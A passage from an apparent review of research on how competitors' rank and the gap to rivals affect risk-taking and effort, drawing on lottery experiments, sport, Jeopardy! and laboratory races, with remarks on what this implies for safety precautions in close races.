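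In both cases, though, the leader becomes more willing to take the shortcut when its rival draws level. This is the main difference from the picture of a reckless laggard and a cautious leader. A close race puts pressure on both sides, while a wide gap relieves it, either because the laggard has given up or because the leader can afford to slow down. (The risk in both cases is private.)

### How the two accounts fit together

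One account concerns risk and the other effort, so a laggard may combine the two differently as the gap grows. When the gap is small, it may put in a lot of effort and need only a modest gamble to catch up. When the gap is moderate, ordinary progress is unlikely to be enough, so the laggard may put in less effort but choose riskier projects. When the gap is so large that even a successful gamble would leave it behind, the laggard quits, as it does beyond the threshold k* in the earlier model of gambling and quitting.

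The best way to tell the accounts apart would be to watch a laggard's budget and project mix after its rival makes an unexpected breakthrough. Moving money from predictable projects to long shots without cutting the budget would support the variance argument, while cutting the budget without changing the mix would support the discouragement effect. The combined account predicts that when the gap is moderate, a laggard will cut its budget and shift what remains toward long shots.

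Another test is what happens when the laggard catches up. The effort models predict that both competitors will spend more. The variance argument alone predicts no change in spending, but it implies that the former laggard will be less willing to take long shots. For safety, it matters whether competitors drop the most precautions when they are level or when they are well behind.

Results alone are poor evidence that a laggard has given up, because one that falls further back may instead have taken a gamble that failed. Looking only at the laggards still racing would also mislead, since it leaves out those that gave up. Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, and they give the effort models mixed support. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, a test of Harris and Vickers's model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind. *Feedback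 in Dynamic Contests* (2025) found a discouragement effect, but it was weaker than predicted and seemed to appear only when the head start was large enough.

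## Why rank itself may change the taste for risk

In the variance argument and the effort models, competitors care about rank only because of the prize, so they don't mind whether they finish second or ninth if the prize is the same. Real people often care about rank itself, which could lead them to take more or less risk than the odds justify.

To test whether rank itself changes the taste for risk, an experimenter has to remove any prize for rank. If moving up a place earns money, people who are behind may gamble simply because it improves their chance of earning it.

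### Gambling to get out of last place

Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2014), in *Last-Place Aversion*, ran a test of this kind with 84 people at a Harvard laboratory, in 14 groups of six. In each of nine rounds, a computer randomly gave the six players different sums, from $1.75 to $3.00 in steps of 25 cents, and showed everyone the ranking. Each player then chose between 13 cents for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of winning 50 cents and a 25% chance of losing a dollar. The gamble was worth 12.5 cents on average, the same as the certain payment apart from rounding. In each session, the experimenters picked one player and one round at random and paid that player their balance from that round. Players earned nothing for their rank, and they could use invented screen names.

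Suppose everyone else takes the sure payment. A last-place player who wins the gamble goes from $1.75 to $2.25 and passes the next player up, who now has $2.13. A player who starts in second to fifth place and loses the gamble drops to last.

Kuziemko and colleagues found that players in last place gambled about 70% of the time, and players in the other five positions about 57% of the time. The rate varied little among those five, so there was no sign of a contest at the top. Earlier laboratory work, in which people couldn't compare themselves with others, had suggested that the poorest player would gamble least, because people tend to take more risk when they have more money.

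For the player in fifth place, second to last, the prediction depends on how far ahead people think. If players ignore what the others will do, or assume that the others choose at random, only the last player can reduce the risk of finishing last by gambling. If players work out each other's best replies, however, the player in fifth place has to worry about being overtaken. Suppose that the bottom two players care only about not being last. The player in fifth place then wants to make the same choice as the last player, because their order is certain to stay the same if both take the sure payment, and stays the same 13 times out of 16 if both gamble. The last player wants to choose differently. This is the problem of the two sailing boats again, and Kuziemko and colleagues show that both players must then choose at random. In the solution to their game, the player in fifth place gambles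 12 times out of 13, and the last player only 4 times out of 13.

In the experiment, players in fifth place behaved like those above them, which fits the simpler ways of thinking. But the pattern changed when Kuziemko and colleagues ran another version, with 72 new participants, in which balances carried over from one round to the next. Players in last place gambled about 12 percentage points more often than the top four, and players in fifth place about 18 points more often. The researchers suspect that more lasting ranks made people think harder about their neighbours. (The difference between the bottom two was small and disappeared once the analysis allowed for players who risked a negative balance.)

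In some rounds of this version, the last player could not overtake the next one even by winning the gamble, if the next one took the sure payment. In those rounds, the bottom two gambled only about 6 percentage points more often than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In the remaining rounds, they gambled about 21 percentage points more often. Being near the bottom seems to have encouraged people to gamble only when winning could raise their rank.

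However, a player in last place cannot fall any lower, so someone who valued every step in the ranking equally would also gamble more from the bottom. Kuziemko and colleagues re-estimated the effect in the original version while allowing for this and several other explanations.

| Other explanation allowed for | Extra gambling in last place (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
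| None | 13.5 | At the 5% level |
| Being in the poorer half of the group | 12.5 | At the 5% level |
| Having a lower rank than in the previous round | 11.0 | At the 5% level |
| Expected change in rank from gambling | 10.9 | Only at the 10% level |
| Dislike of inequality | 17.9 | Only at the 10% level |
| A steady effect of rank from top to bottom | 10.4 | No |

The effect never disappears, but the estimates become less certain. The experiment was probably too small to distinguish a strong dislike of last place in particular from a milder dislike of every low rank.

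### Sharing money, and two failed replications

Kuziemko and colleagues also looked for last-place aversion in decisions that involve no gambling. In another six-player game, players held between $1 and $6 and had to give a neighbour in the ranking $2 that did not come out of their own balance. Those in the middle chose between the player just above and the player just below, and giving to the player below meant being overtaken. Players gave to the poorer candidate about 75% of the time, but those in second-to-last place did so less than 60% of the time. They also surveyed 489 American workers about the minimum wage. Nearly 80% wanted it raised, but workers who earned up to a dollar more than the minimum were about 14 percentage points less likely to agree, after allowing for wages, background and politics. A rise would have left many of them on the lowest legal wage.

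The result on sharing has not held up well. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, and eleven replicated. Each sample was large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. From the last-place study, they retested how second-to-last players behaved in the six-player sharing game, a result they picked at random from several equally central ones. FORRT's *Last-Place Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this attempt as a failure. The original evidence was already weak, since the main comparison was significant only at the 10% level.

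Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also found no last-place aversion when they repeated the study. When they changed the design so that people kept the same rank from round to round, people found last place distinctly more unpleasant than any other rank. People at most ranks also disliked rank reversals, in which one person overtakes another.

A dislike of reversals would explain some of the reluctance in the sharing game, because giving $2 to the player below always changed the order. It would not explain why second-to-last players should be the most reluctant. In a race, people who dislike being overtaken have a reason to be careful whenever a rival is close behind, whether or not they are leading.

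Last-place aversion probably exists, but it seems to depend on whether people hold their rank long enough to care about it. Both replications were about how people share money. The finding that last place makes people gamble, which is more relevant to races, still rests mainly on two lottery experiments with 156 participants in total.

### The pull of first place

The players in those lotteries had done nothing to earn their ranks. Shechter and Hardisty (2020), in *Preferences for rank in competition*, suggest that this may be why nobody competed for first place, because a contest of effort makes people want to win in a way that a random gift of money does not. They asked more than 3,000 people to imagine anonymous contests without prizes, such as taking the most steps in a month or solving the most puzzles in ten minutes.

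Shechter and Hardisty had each participant choose between a strategy that guaranteed a particular rank, such as third out of six, and one that led to either first place or last. They varied the odds until the participant had no clear preference. Suppose last place is worth 0 and first place is worth 1. If a participant finds a guaranteed third place just as good as a 56% chance of first and a 44% chance of last, they value third place at 0.56.

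Suppose a person values the six ranks, from first to last, at 1, 0.70, 0.56, 0.42, 0.25 and 0. From second place, an even chance of first or third is worth 0.78, more than the 0.70 from staying put, so this person takes the risk to try to reach first. From fifth place, an even chance of fourth or last is worth 0.21, less than the 0.25 from staying put, so the same person avoids the risk of coming last.

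Shechter and Hardisty found the same general pattern in all three studies, and the step from first to second place mattered more to people than the step from second-to-last to last. The contests were imaginary, so people may choose differently when they have something to lose. In the lottery experiments, players in second-to-last place were no more cautious than those above them, and were sometimes bolder. One possible reason is that the lottery players faced a real opponent who might overtake them, while Shechter and Hardisty's participants could choose a guaranteed rank.

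Rank may also change how hard people try, although the evidence about the bottom of the ranking is mixed. Gill, Kissová and colleagues (*First-Place Loving and Last-Place Loathing*, 2018) found that people in a laboratory task increased their effort most after learning that they had come first or last. But Kuziemko and colleagues cite an experiment by Tran and Zeckhauser in which telling students their exam rank made only the high-ranked ones study more. They also point out that people in last place can give up or start comparing themselves with a different group. Last-place aversion therefore doesn't have to lead to gambling.

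### Targets, losses and ruin

People also judge their results against an aspiration level, the line they draw between success and failure. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) used interviews and surveys of executives to build an account of risk around such targets. The executives tended to think risks were more justified when they were missing a target than when they were sure of meeting it, but most were unwilling to risk the firm's survival.

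A target plays the same role as a rival's score in the variance argument, even when there is no rival. The laboratory choosing between a certain 10 units of progress and an even chance of 4 or 16 should take the risky project if its managers regard 12 units as success, and the steady one if they regard 8 as enough.

Now suppose that the laboratory will close if it makes fewer than 5 units of progress. With a target of 12, the risky project meets the target half the time and closes the laboratory half the time. March and Shapira (1992), in *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention*, argued that the choice then depends on whether managers focus on the target or on survival. In their model, managers who focus on the target take more risk the further they fall below it, while those who focus on survival take less risk as ruin comes closer. Two firms with identical results could therefore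 behave in opposite ways. This makes the account realistic but hard to test, since almost any behaviour fits it unless the researcher knows in advance what the managers were focusing on.

In the lottery with accumulating balances, players may have treated zero as a survival line. They were about 18 percentage points less likely to gamble if a loss would take their balance below zero. They could not end up in debt, though, because the experimenters added $20 to the balance of whoever was paid.

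Caution should be greatest just above the target, where a small setback turns success into failure. A competitor well above the target can lose some ground and still meet it, so it may become bolder. The leader in Liu's model may also gamble once its lead is long, but it does so to drive its rival out.

The aspiration account also implies that a firm's risk-taking need not follow its position in the race. A leader that promised its investors a two-year lead but has a lead of six months is below its target, while a laggard that expected to be three years behind but is only one year behind is above its own. If targets matter more than rank, this leader should take the long shots, although a researcher who knew only the order of the firms would expect the laggard to take them.

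For someone who has just lost money, the natural target is often to get back to even. Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, offered people choices that followed a win or a loss:

- **After winning $30**, 70% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $9.
- **After losing $30**, only 40% accepted the same bet.
- **After losing $30**, 60% preferred a one-in-three chance of winning $30 to a certain $10.

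People were more careful after a loss, but many would gamble if they had a chance to win back everything they had lost. The two bets aren't fully comparable, because the $9 bet could deepen the loss and the $30 bet could not. Still, the result fits the behaviour of the lottery players near the bottom, who gambled more only when a win could move them up. A laggard who behaved this way would ignore small gambles and favour one large enough to draw level. People who had just won were the readiest to take the $9 bet, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a cautious leader.

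### When trouble makes organisations rigid

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, reviewed research on how individuals, groups and organisations react to threats, and expected almost the opposite of a desperate gamble. People under stress take in less information and fall back on what they already know. Groups press their members to agree. In organisations, senior managers take more decisions themselves, cut costs and insist on standard procedures, so the organisation does more of what it has always done. This can work well against a familiar threat, but it can be disastrous if conditions have changed and the old routine is the problem.

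A firm that becomes rigid when it falls behind will stick to its usual line of research when, according to the variance argument, it should try something else. Rigidity could therefore explain why a laggard might keep spending but take no long shots, which neither the variance argument nor the discouragement effect predicts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. March and Shapira focused on how uncertain a choice's results are, and Staw and colleagues on how new the choice is. A firm that keeps putting money into a failing technology is rigid, but its results may be very uncertain. A researcher would call the firm cautious after counting its new projects, but might call it bold after measuring the swings in its profits.

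The severity of a firm's trouble may also matter. A firm that narrowly misses a target has a reason to search for something better, and enough money and time to do so. For a firm that may not survive the year, March and Shapira's survival line and the rigidity thesis both predict few new gambles. In March and Shapira's account, managers hold back because they are watching the danger, while in Staw and colleagues' account, the threat has stopped them from seeing the alternatives. The variance argument instead predicts more gambling, since a firm about to fail has little to lose.

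Rigidity could either protect or weaken precautions. Safety checks are often standard procedures, which a threatened organisation might enforce more strictly. But they also cost money and take time, and managers who are cutting costs everywhere may cut the checks too.

### From six players to two firms, or nine

In a race between two firms, the firm in second place is also last, so the desire to be first is indistinguishable from the dislike of being last. Everything the managers feel about rank reduces to one quantity, how much they prefer winning to losing.

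That quantity works like a larger prize. If effort is fixed and only winning matters, a larger prize doesn't change which gamble gives the best chance of winning, so the conclusion of the variance argument stays the same. But it does change how much money the managers will give up for a better chance. A laggard whose managers hate losing might pay for a gamble that a purely commercial firm would refuse, and a leader whose managers love winning might pay more to protect its lead. Such feelings would strengthen the usual pattern of bold laggards and careful leaders, but researchers who saw that pattern in a two-firm race could not tell whether feelings about rank had contributed to it.

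In a race among nine firms, only one of the eight behind the leader is last. If firms behaved like the people in these experiments, the ninth would gamble to escape last place and the second to take first. The eighth might be cautious, as Shechter and Hardisty's results suggest, or take risks, as in the lottery with accumulating balances. The firms in the middle would have no particular preference for or against risk. A close second that takes long shots is therefore not an example of last-place aversion. It may want to be first, have missed a target, or simply have calculated its odds.

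Last place is also harder to identify outside a laboratory. Kuziemko and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody is last in the American income distribution, so their theory applies there only if people compare themselves with a narrower group. A firm that ranks ninth in the world may be first in its own country, and its managers may feel like leaders. A firm's decisions also involve boards, budgets and investors, whereas the lottery players decided alone, in seconds, with about a dollar at stake.

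Caring about rank may also weaken the fear of a shared disaster. A lottery player who lost the gamble lost a dollar and usually fell in the ranking, but if all six players had lost a dollar, the ranking would not have changed. The more people care about rank rather than how well off they are, the less a harm that strikes everyone equally will deter them, compared with a private loss of the same size. None of these experiments included a shared harm, but if this inference is right, it applies to anyone who cares about rank, including a leader who badly wants to stay first.

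## Who takes risks in sport and game shows

The lottery players had little money at stake and no practice. Professional athletes and quiz champions have careers and large prizes at stake and have made similar decisions many times, so the variance argument is most likely to describe their behaviour. Sport also has a public score, so researchers can see who was ahead at each decision.

### Weightlifters

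Weightlifters publicly declare a weight before each attempt, which reveals how much risk they are taking. They have three attempts at the snatch, which brings the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, which takes two. The final score is the sum of the heaviest successful lift of each kind. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail.

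Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied the weights that 3,763 weightlifters announced they would attempt at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. The announced weight measures risk and the lift itself measures performance, whereas in most sports researchers have to infer both from the result. For realistic weights, announcing a heavier one widens the spread of a lifter's possible results without raising the average.

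Lifters in first place took the least risk. Announced weights rose from first to sixth place, where they were at least 1.8 kg higher than in first. This difference is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler estimate, which allows less for the effect of earlier attempts on rank, gives 0.9 kg. Announced weights fell again below sixth place, and after seventeenth they were no different from those in first.

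The largest differences were between first and second place and between third and fourth. The variance argument predicts both, since a lifter in first place cannot move up and a lifter in third risks losing a medal that a lifter in fourth does not have. Far down the ranking, even a successful gamble is unlikely to bring a medal. Lifters also announced 1.2 kg more when only the rival above was close than when the rivals above and below were both close, and 1.2 kg less when only the rival below was close.

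Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the additional 1.8 kg reduced a sixth-placed lifter's chance by about two points. Genakos and Pagliero did not work out whether such gambles won more medals. They found that, at a given weight, lifters were at least 10% more likely to succeed when sixth than when first. They suspect psychological pressure, because lifters also did worse in more prestigious competitions and when many rivals had similar scores. A leader who expects to be nervous has a reason besides protecting the lead to choose a lighter weight.

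### Basketball teams

*Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments* (Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, 2010) measured risk by the share of shots that teams took from three-point range in the 2007–08 season of the National Basketball Association (NBA). Teams attempted more three-pointers when they were behind in a match. This was a mistake in the vast majority of cases, and improved the chance of winning only for teams that were a long way behind.

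Trailing teams therefore seem to gamble too soon. Goldman and Rao, in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?*, agree with Skinner that a team with many possessions left should simply maximise its points. By the threshold in Skinner's example, a team six points down should shoot as usual with 40 possessions left and switch to three-pointers with ten left.

Marginal Revolution's *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking* (2016) quotes a study by Böheim, Freudenthaler and Lackner that compared the NBA with the women's league, the WNBA. Men's teams took more risk towards the end of a match when a successful gamble could win it, while women's teams took less, and the difference grew as time ran out. But the men's teams did not increase their risk when defeat meant losing the tournament.

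The variance argument doesn't explain that last result, since higher stakes don't change which shots give the best chance of winning. A team focused on survival may play safe even when doing so makes elimination more likely. The difference between the leagues is harder to interpret because men's and women's teams may differ in long-range shooting accuracy, and so in which gambles are worth taking.

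### Champions on *Jeopardy!*

In the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, three contestants build up scores and then bet any part of them on a final clue. Normally only first place matters, and a large bet by the leader can be the cautious choice. J! Archive's *Help*, a glossary of the show's terms, gives the rule of thumb that the leader should bet enough to stay ahead even if the closest rival doubles their score.

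This bet can make it sensible for the laggard not to gamble, because the leader may now fall behind by answering wrongly. Suppose the leader has $10,000 and the second-placed player has $7,000. The leader bets $4,001, finishing with $14,001 after a right answer or $5,999 after a wrong one. A second-placed player who bets everything wins only if they are right and the leader is wrong, while one who bets nothing wins whenever the leader is wrong. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, a paper on IBM's quiz-playing computer, notes that betting nothing may help a second-placed player with at least two-thirds of the leader's score.

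The show's Tournament of Champions has different incentives. Each of its first rounds had five games, and the five winners and the four highest-scoring losers advanced to the semi-finals. That was nine of the fifteen players, and Gaba and colleagues recommend safe play in contests where more than half the entrants succeed.

Elizabeth Boyle and Zur Shapira examined 55 of these games from 1990 to 2001. According to the Huffington Post (2011), they found that a player who finished with $8,000 had an 80% chance of advancing without winning, and that $9,300 made it almost certain. Yet more than half of the leaders bet to win, and 56% of those were eliminated. Even among leaders with $9,300 or more, 43% bet something. Boyle said that excessive risk was much more common among leaders than among followers.

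In one game in 2001, the leader had $7,800 and the second-placed player had $7,000. The leader bet $6,201, enough to win by a dollar if the rival bet everything and both answered correctly. Both answered wrongly, and the leader fell to $1,599 and lost to the rival, who had bet only $1,000. With a $200 bet, the leader would have won despite the wrong answer, and a correct answer would have brought the total to $8,000. The large bet made sense only if the leader was at least about 80% sure of answering correctly.

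In *The Liability of Leading*, Boyle and Shapira argue that this happens because leaders focus their attention on staying first, while followers switch between trying to take first place and trying to survive. The players probably weren't acting out of ignorance, because they knew the thresholds. Habit may have played a part, because these champions had reached the tournament by winning ordinary games, where the covering bet is usually right.

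The percentages probably overstate the error. A leader with $12,000 who bets $1,000 counts towards the 43% but risks almost nothing, and some of the leaders who were eliminated might have lost anyway. Followers also made strategic mistakes. An earlier analysis, *Aspiration and Survival in “Jeopardy!”* (Boyle and Shapira, 2003), found that very few players in the tournament chose the best bet given what their opponents were likely to bet.

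### Racing drivers with rivals close behind

The clearest contrary case comes from NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organisation. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) used crashes to measure risk-taking. They found that drivers took more risk when more competitors were capable of overtaking them in the standings, which they call crowding from below.

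This is surprising if every place in the standings is worth something. A driver with many rivals just behind has a reason to be cautious, because one bad race can lose several places and a good one may gain few. Lifters did become more cautious when the rival below was close and the rival above was out of reach.

One possible explanation is the number of pursuers. In the earlier example, a leader was 10 points ahead of a gambling rival. Suppose there are now more rivals, each 10 points behind and with independent luck, and only first place counts.

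| Gambling rivals behind the leader | Leader wins by playing safe | Leader wins by gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 64% |
| 2 | 48% | 48% |
| 8 | 7% | 22% |

With eight rivals, at least one will probably do very well. The leader is ahead of each of them but will probably lose to whichever one is luckiest, so it should take risks as an underdog would. The weightlifting data offer some support, since lifters also announced heavier weights when an unusually large share of the field was within 10 kg of them, above or below. The example fits NASCAR only loosely because drivers also gain from finishing second or tenth.

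The other explanation is that the two sports involve different types of risk. Choosing a heavier barbell lowers a lifter's average result, whereas driving closer to the limit makes a car faster on most laps but also more likely to crash. Aggressive driving is therefore more like cutting safety precautions than like gambling, and it is as useful for defending a place as for gaining one. If this is right, the NASCAR result is compatible with the lifters' behaviour and is more relevant for predicting who will give up precautions.

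Crashes measure risk-taking less precisely than announced weights do, because a crash can also result from a mistake, a mechanical failure or another driver's choice. Pressure may cause mistakes even in drivers who have not decided to take extra risk, just as lifters under pressure failed more often at weights they could otherwise have lifted.

### Does being slightly behind make a team try harder?

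Other research examines how being behind affects effort. Berger and Pope (2011), in *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, analysed more than 18,000 professional basketball games and found that teams one point behind at half-time won more often than teams one point ahead. They argued that a small deficit motivates players because they see the opponent's score as a target they have just missed.

Berger and Pope compared basketball teams that were just ahead at half-time with teams that were just behind. A single late basket can decide which group a team falls into, so the two groups should be about equally skilled. Each extra point of half-time lead still adds roughly four percentage points to a team's chance of winning. To account for this, they used a method called regression discontinuity, which fits one line to the teams that were ahead and another to those that were behind, then checks whether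 the chance of winning jumps where the lines reach a margin of zero.

*Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2020) repeated the test on four sports. In the table, a positive number means that being slightly behind helped.

| Matches | Number | Estimated effect on chance of winning (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, original period | 17,535 | 8.3 | 1.6 to 15.0 |
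| NBA, other seasons | 17,001 | 0.9 | −5.6 to 7.4 |
| College basketball, original period | 40,216 | 2.1 | −2.4 to 6.7 |
| College basketball, later seasons | 53,751 | −0.1 | −4.3 to 4.0 |
| WNBA | 4,499 | 6.0 | −8.4 to 20.4 |
| Australian football | 21,567 | −2.3 | −7.0 to 2.5 |
| American football | 17,614 | −0.1 | −9.3 to 9.1 |
| Rugby | 13,085 | 3.6 | −4.2 to 11.4 |
| All matches | 185,268 | 1.2 | −0.8 to 3.3 |
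| All except the original periods | 127,517 | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

The effect appeared clearly only in the NBA seasons Berger and Pope used. Several of the other samples are too small to be convincing alone, but together they are informative. If the true effect were 5.8 points, the low end of the range Berger and Pope reported for the NBA, there would be only a 1.7% chance that none of the new samples showed a significant effect.

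Klein Teeselink and colleagues considered whether refereeing could explain the exception. One NBA referee was betting on games during part of the original period, and another study found that referees tended to favour trailing teams. But it isn't clear why such a bias would produce a jump at a half-time margin of zero. Klein Teeselink and colleagues think the original finding was most likely due to chance.

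The new result fits the effort models, in which a one-point gap barely changes what either side stands to gain. It doesn't count against the discouragement effect, because these teams were only just behind. Klein Teeselink and colleagues cite tennis studies that found such an effect. Even if being slightly behind at half-time had made teams win more often, that wouldn't have proved they tried harder, since they might have chosen better shots.

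### Separating skill from position

Weaker competitors are behind more often, so comparisons of leaders with laggards are hard to interpret. If weak basketball teams rely on three-pointers because they struggle to score near the basket, trailing teams will take more three-pointers than leading teams even if no team reacts to the score.

Genakos and Pagliero's estimates of lifters' success depended heavily on which lifters were compared. When they allowed only for each athlete's general ability, the year and the type of competition, lifters in sixth place were about 5 percentage points less likely than leaders to succeed at a given weight. When they compared each lifter with the same lifter at other stages of the same competition, those in sixth place were about 20 points more likely to succeed. Correcting for the effect of each lift on the next ranking reduced this advantage by at least half.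 The finding about announced weights was much more stable and kept the same shape under every method.

The studies differ in how far chance decided who was behind.

| Study | What put competitors ahead or behind | Was position random? |
|---|---|---|
| Weightlifting | Earlier lifts in the same competition | Partly. Ranks changed a lot, but a failed lift also tells a lifter about their form that day |
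| NBA three-pointers | The score so far | No |
| *Jeopardy!* | Knowledge, speed and earlier bets | No. Leaders may also be more confident of the final answer |
| NASCAR | Earlier results | No |
| Half-time scores | Often a single basket | Nearly, but only when the gap is very small |

The half-time comparison controls for skill best, but it works only for close games, where the theories predict the smallest response. The variance argument implies that a team 15 points down should respond strongly, but the comparison can't test this because no late basket could have put that team 15 points up instead.

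Golf offers another way to separate skill from position. In match play, two golfers compete hole by hole, and a golfer who plays a hole badly loses only that hole, however many strokes it takes. After a bad start, the stronger player may be behind. Ozbeklik and Smith (2017), in *Risk taking in competition*, used 579 professional matches from 2003 to 2013 to separate the effect of the score from the effects of differences in ability, the number of holes left and the difficulty of the hole. McFall and Rotthoff (2020), in *Risk-taking dynamics in tournaments*, concentrated on the second shot at par-five holes because golfers there often have to choose between a daring shot and a conservative one, with little in between.

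In many soccer ties that consist of two matches, a random draw decides which team hosts the first. Hosts tend to win more often, so chance helps to determine who is ahead after one match. *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, by Frank Müller-Langer and Patrick Andreoli-Versbach, used such ties to test Cabral's prediction about leaders and laggards. They found no evidence that teams played the second match differently after losing the first. This is the most carefully randomised test, and it is less favourable to the prediction than the weightlifting data. But a soccer team has fewer ways to add variance than a lifter, who can name a heavier weight, and a modest change in tactics may be hard to detect.

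### Private risks under fixed rules

Sport and game shows provide good evidence of how people respond to being ahead or behind when the rules and prizes are fixed and the risk falls mostly on the person who takes it, as with a failed lift or a lost bet. A lifter who attempts too much cannot deprive the whole field of medals, so these studies cannot show whether a laggard would avoid a gamble that might ruin everyone, or whether a leader would slow down somewhat to protect its rivals.

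Collisions between racing drivers come closest to a shared disaster, because one driver's aggression can end another's race. Greve, a blogger on organisational research, describes a 2018 study of Formula One by Piezunka, Lee, Haynes and Bothner. Drivers of similar age collided especially often if they also had similar status, or if they were high in the rankings near the end of the season. This fits the idea that close races are more dangerous. But if two drivers competing for the championship put each other out of a race, neither scores, so the one who was ahead in the standings stays ahead. A disaster that ended the championship would take away that lead as well.

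## Who takes risks in laboratory contests and races

An experimenter can choose at random who starts ahead, so the laggards in a laboratory need not be weaker players than the leaders. The players are usually students or online volunteers competing for a few pounds or euros, and have had far less practice than a weightlifter or a quiz champion. But the experimenter knows every option they had and can often work out which one gave them the best chance of winning.

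### Contests with a safe and a risky option

In the simplest design, used by Nieken and Sliwka (2010) in *Risk-taking tournaments*, two players each choose once, at the same time, between a safe and a risky strategy. In their model, the best choice depends on the size of any lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed and fail together. If they do, a leader can cancel out a laggard's gamble by copying it, so a leader who takes the risky option may be protecting a lead. Most players made roughly the choices that are best in the model.

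Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, in *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*, let only one player in each pair choose the risk. They based the game on an election between a favourite and an underdog, although the instructions to the 720 students in Cologne didn't mention politics. The underdog had to pay more to try hard, but did not start with fewer points. All players switched between the two roles.

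A player who tried hard added one point to their score. The computer then added a random number to the risk-taker's score, between −2 and 2 if they had chosen low risk and between −4 and 4 if they had chosen high risk. The higher score won 100 units of play money. If only the favourite tried hard, they won 75% of the time under low risk and 62.5% under high risk. The best choice of risk depended on how much it cost to try hard.

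| Cost of trying hard (underdog, favourite) | Best choice in theory | Underdogs who chose high risk | Favourites who chose high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 8 | High for the underdog, low for the favourite | 73% | 32% |
| 24 and 8 | High for both | 59% | 33% |
| 24 and 22 | High for both | 49% | 52% |

When the costs were furthest apart, most players in both roles chose as the variance argument predicts. Underdogs gambled less often as their disadvantage shrank, although in theory they should have gambled in all three cases. The 59% in the middle row is only weak evidence of a preference for high risk, since it narrowly misses significance at the 5% level.

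Favourites were cautious even in the middle case, where high risk is in theory their best choice. Under low risk, trying hard raises the underdog's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is worth 25 units and just covers the cost of 24. Under high risk it adds only 12.5 points, so the underdog should give up, which raises the favourite's chance from 50% to 62.5%. But about half the underdogs didn't try hard even under low risk. Against this mix of underdogs, a hard-working favourite who plays safe wins 62.5% of the time, as often as it would under high risk if every underdog gave up, so the favourites lost nothing by being cautious.

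When costs were nearly equal, about half the players in each role chose high risk. More than 70% of those who chose low risk tried hard, compared with fewer than 30% of those who chose high risk. Some players apparently chose high risk to avoid competing through expensive effort, as in Hvide's model, while others preferred to keep control of the result. Kräkel and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Nieken with two equal players produced a similar split. The amount of risk that nearly equal players take may therefore depend more on a wish to save effort than on whether they are ahead or behind.

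In this experiment, the evidence that leaders play safe is more consistent than the evidence that laggards gamble. Lee (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournaments with Interim Performance Feedback*, found more support for the prediction that laggards gamble in a longer race. Pairs competed over 24 rounds and played matching pennies three times in each round. Before each round, both players saw the score and chose how to earn points. The safe rule gave one point for each win, and the long shot gave nine points for winning all three games and nothing otherwise. A player wins all three only one time in eight, so the long shot averaged about 1.1 points a round and the safe rule 1.5.

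Players won roughly half their games of matching pennies, so skill had little effect on who was ahead. In theory, a laggard who is one or two points behind should keep to the safe rule, because it scores more on average. But a laggard who is four points behind with one round left cannot win with the safe rule, which yields at most three points. The long shot gives that player a 12.5% chance of winning.

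When the safe rule was the right choice according to the theory, players chose it 95% of the time. When the long shot was the right choice, laggards took it 74% of the time, and 81% of the time if it was better whatever the leader did. They may have followed the theory more closely than the underdogs in Cologne because effort played no part in this race, which made their problem simpler.

Under the model, leaders should also take a long shot in a few positions where nine points would put them out of reach, but leaders in those positions mostly kept to the safe rule. Attitudes to risk made a difference only among leaders for whom the two rules were equally good. Laggards who could no longer win mostly chose the long shot anyway, perhaps because they still cared how much they lost by.

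Players can also be too timid, whether they are ahead or behind. In *Hold or roll*, Seale, Stein and Rapoport (2014) studied "jeopardy race games", in which a contestant can either keep what they have and let the rival move, or go on accumulating at the risk of a temporary setback. In three experiments, contestants chose the riskless option more often than in equilibrium. The bias became much smaller when they had to commit in advance to how long they would pursue the risky course, which suggests that they were reluctant to risk a fresh gain and had not simply misjudged the odds. Laggards with this bias might still gamble more than leaders, but less than they should, like the hockey coaches who pull the goalie too late.

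### How hard people try when ahead or behind

Experiments on effort agree less well. Zizzo's (2002) test of the Harris and Vickers model gave the theory only limited support. Leaders didn't outspend followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap didn't leave the leader as the only serious investor. Tied players invested more near the end of the race, as the model predicts, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so the result may have had nothing to do with being tied.

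Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a pattern closer to the effort models. Their 94 players competed in pairs, and the first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8. If both players bought at least one, each received one extra point. Some races began level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead. Players swapped sides in the next race, so everyone had both the head start and the handicap.

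In equilibrium, players who are level both buy two points. A laggard who is at least two points behind stops at once, and the leader then continues at the cheaper pace. In the experiment, players bought the most when level, averaging about 1.7 points a round, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and about 0.9 for laggards. Laggards gave up more slowly than they would in equilibrium.

| Gap at the start of the round | Laggards who bought nothing | Laggards who bought two points | Leaders who bought two points |
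|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 points | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 points | 53% | 31% | 51% |

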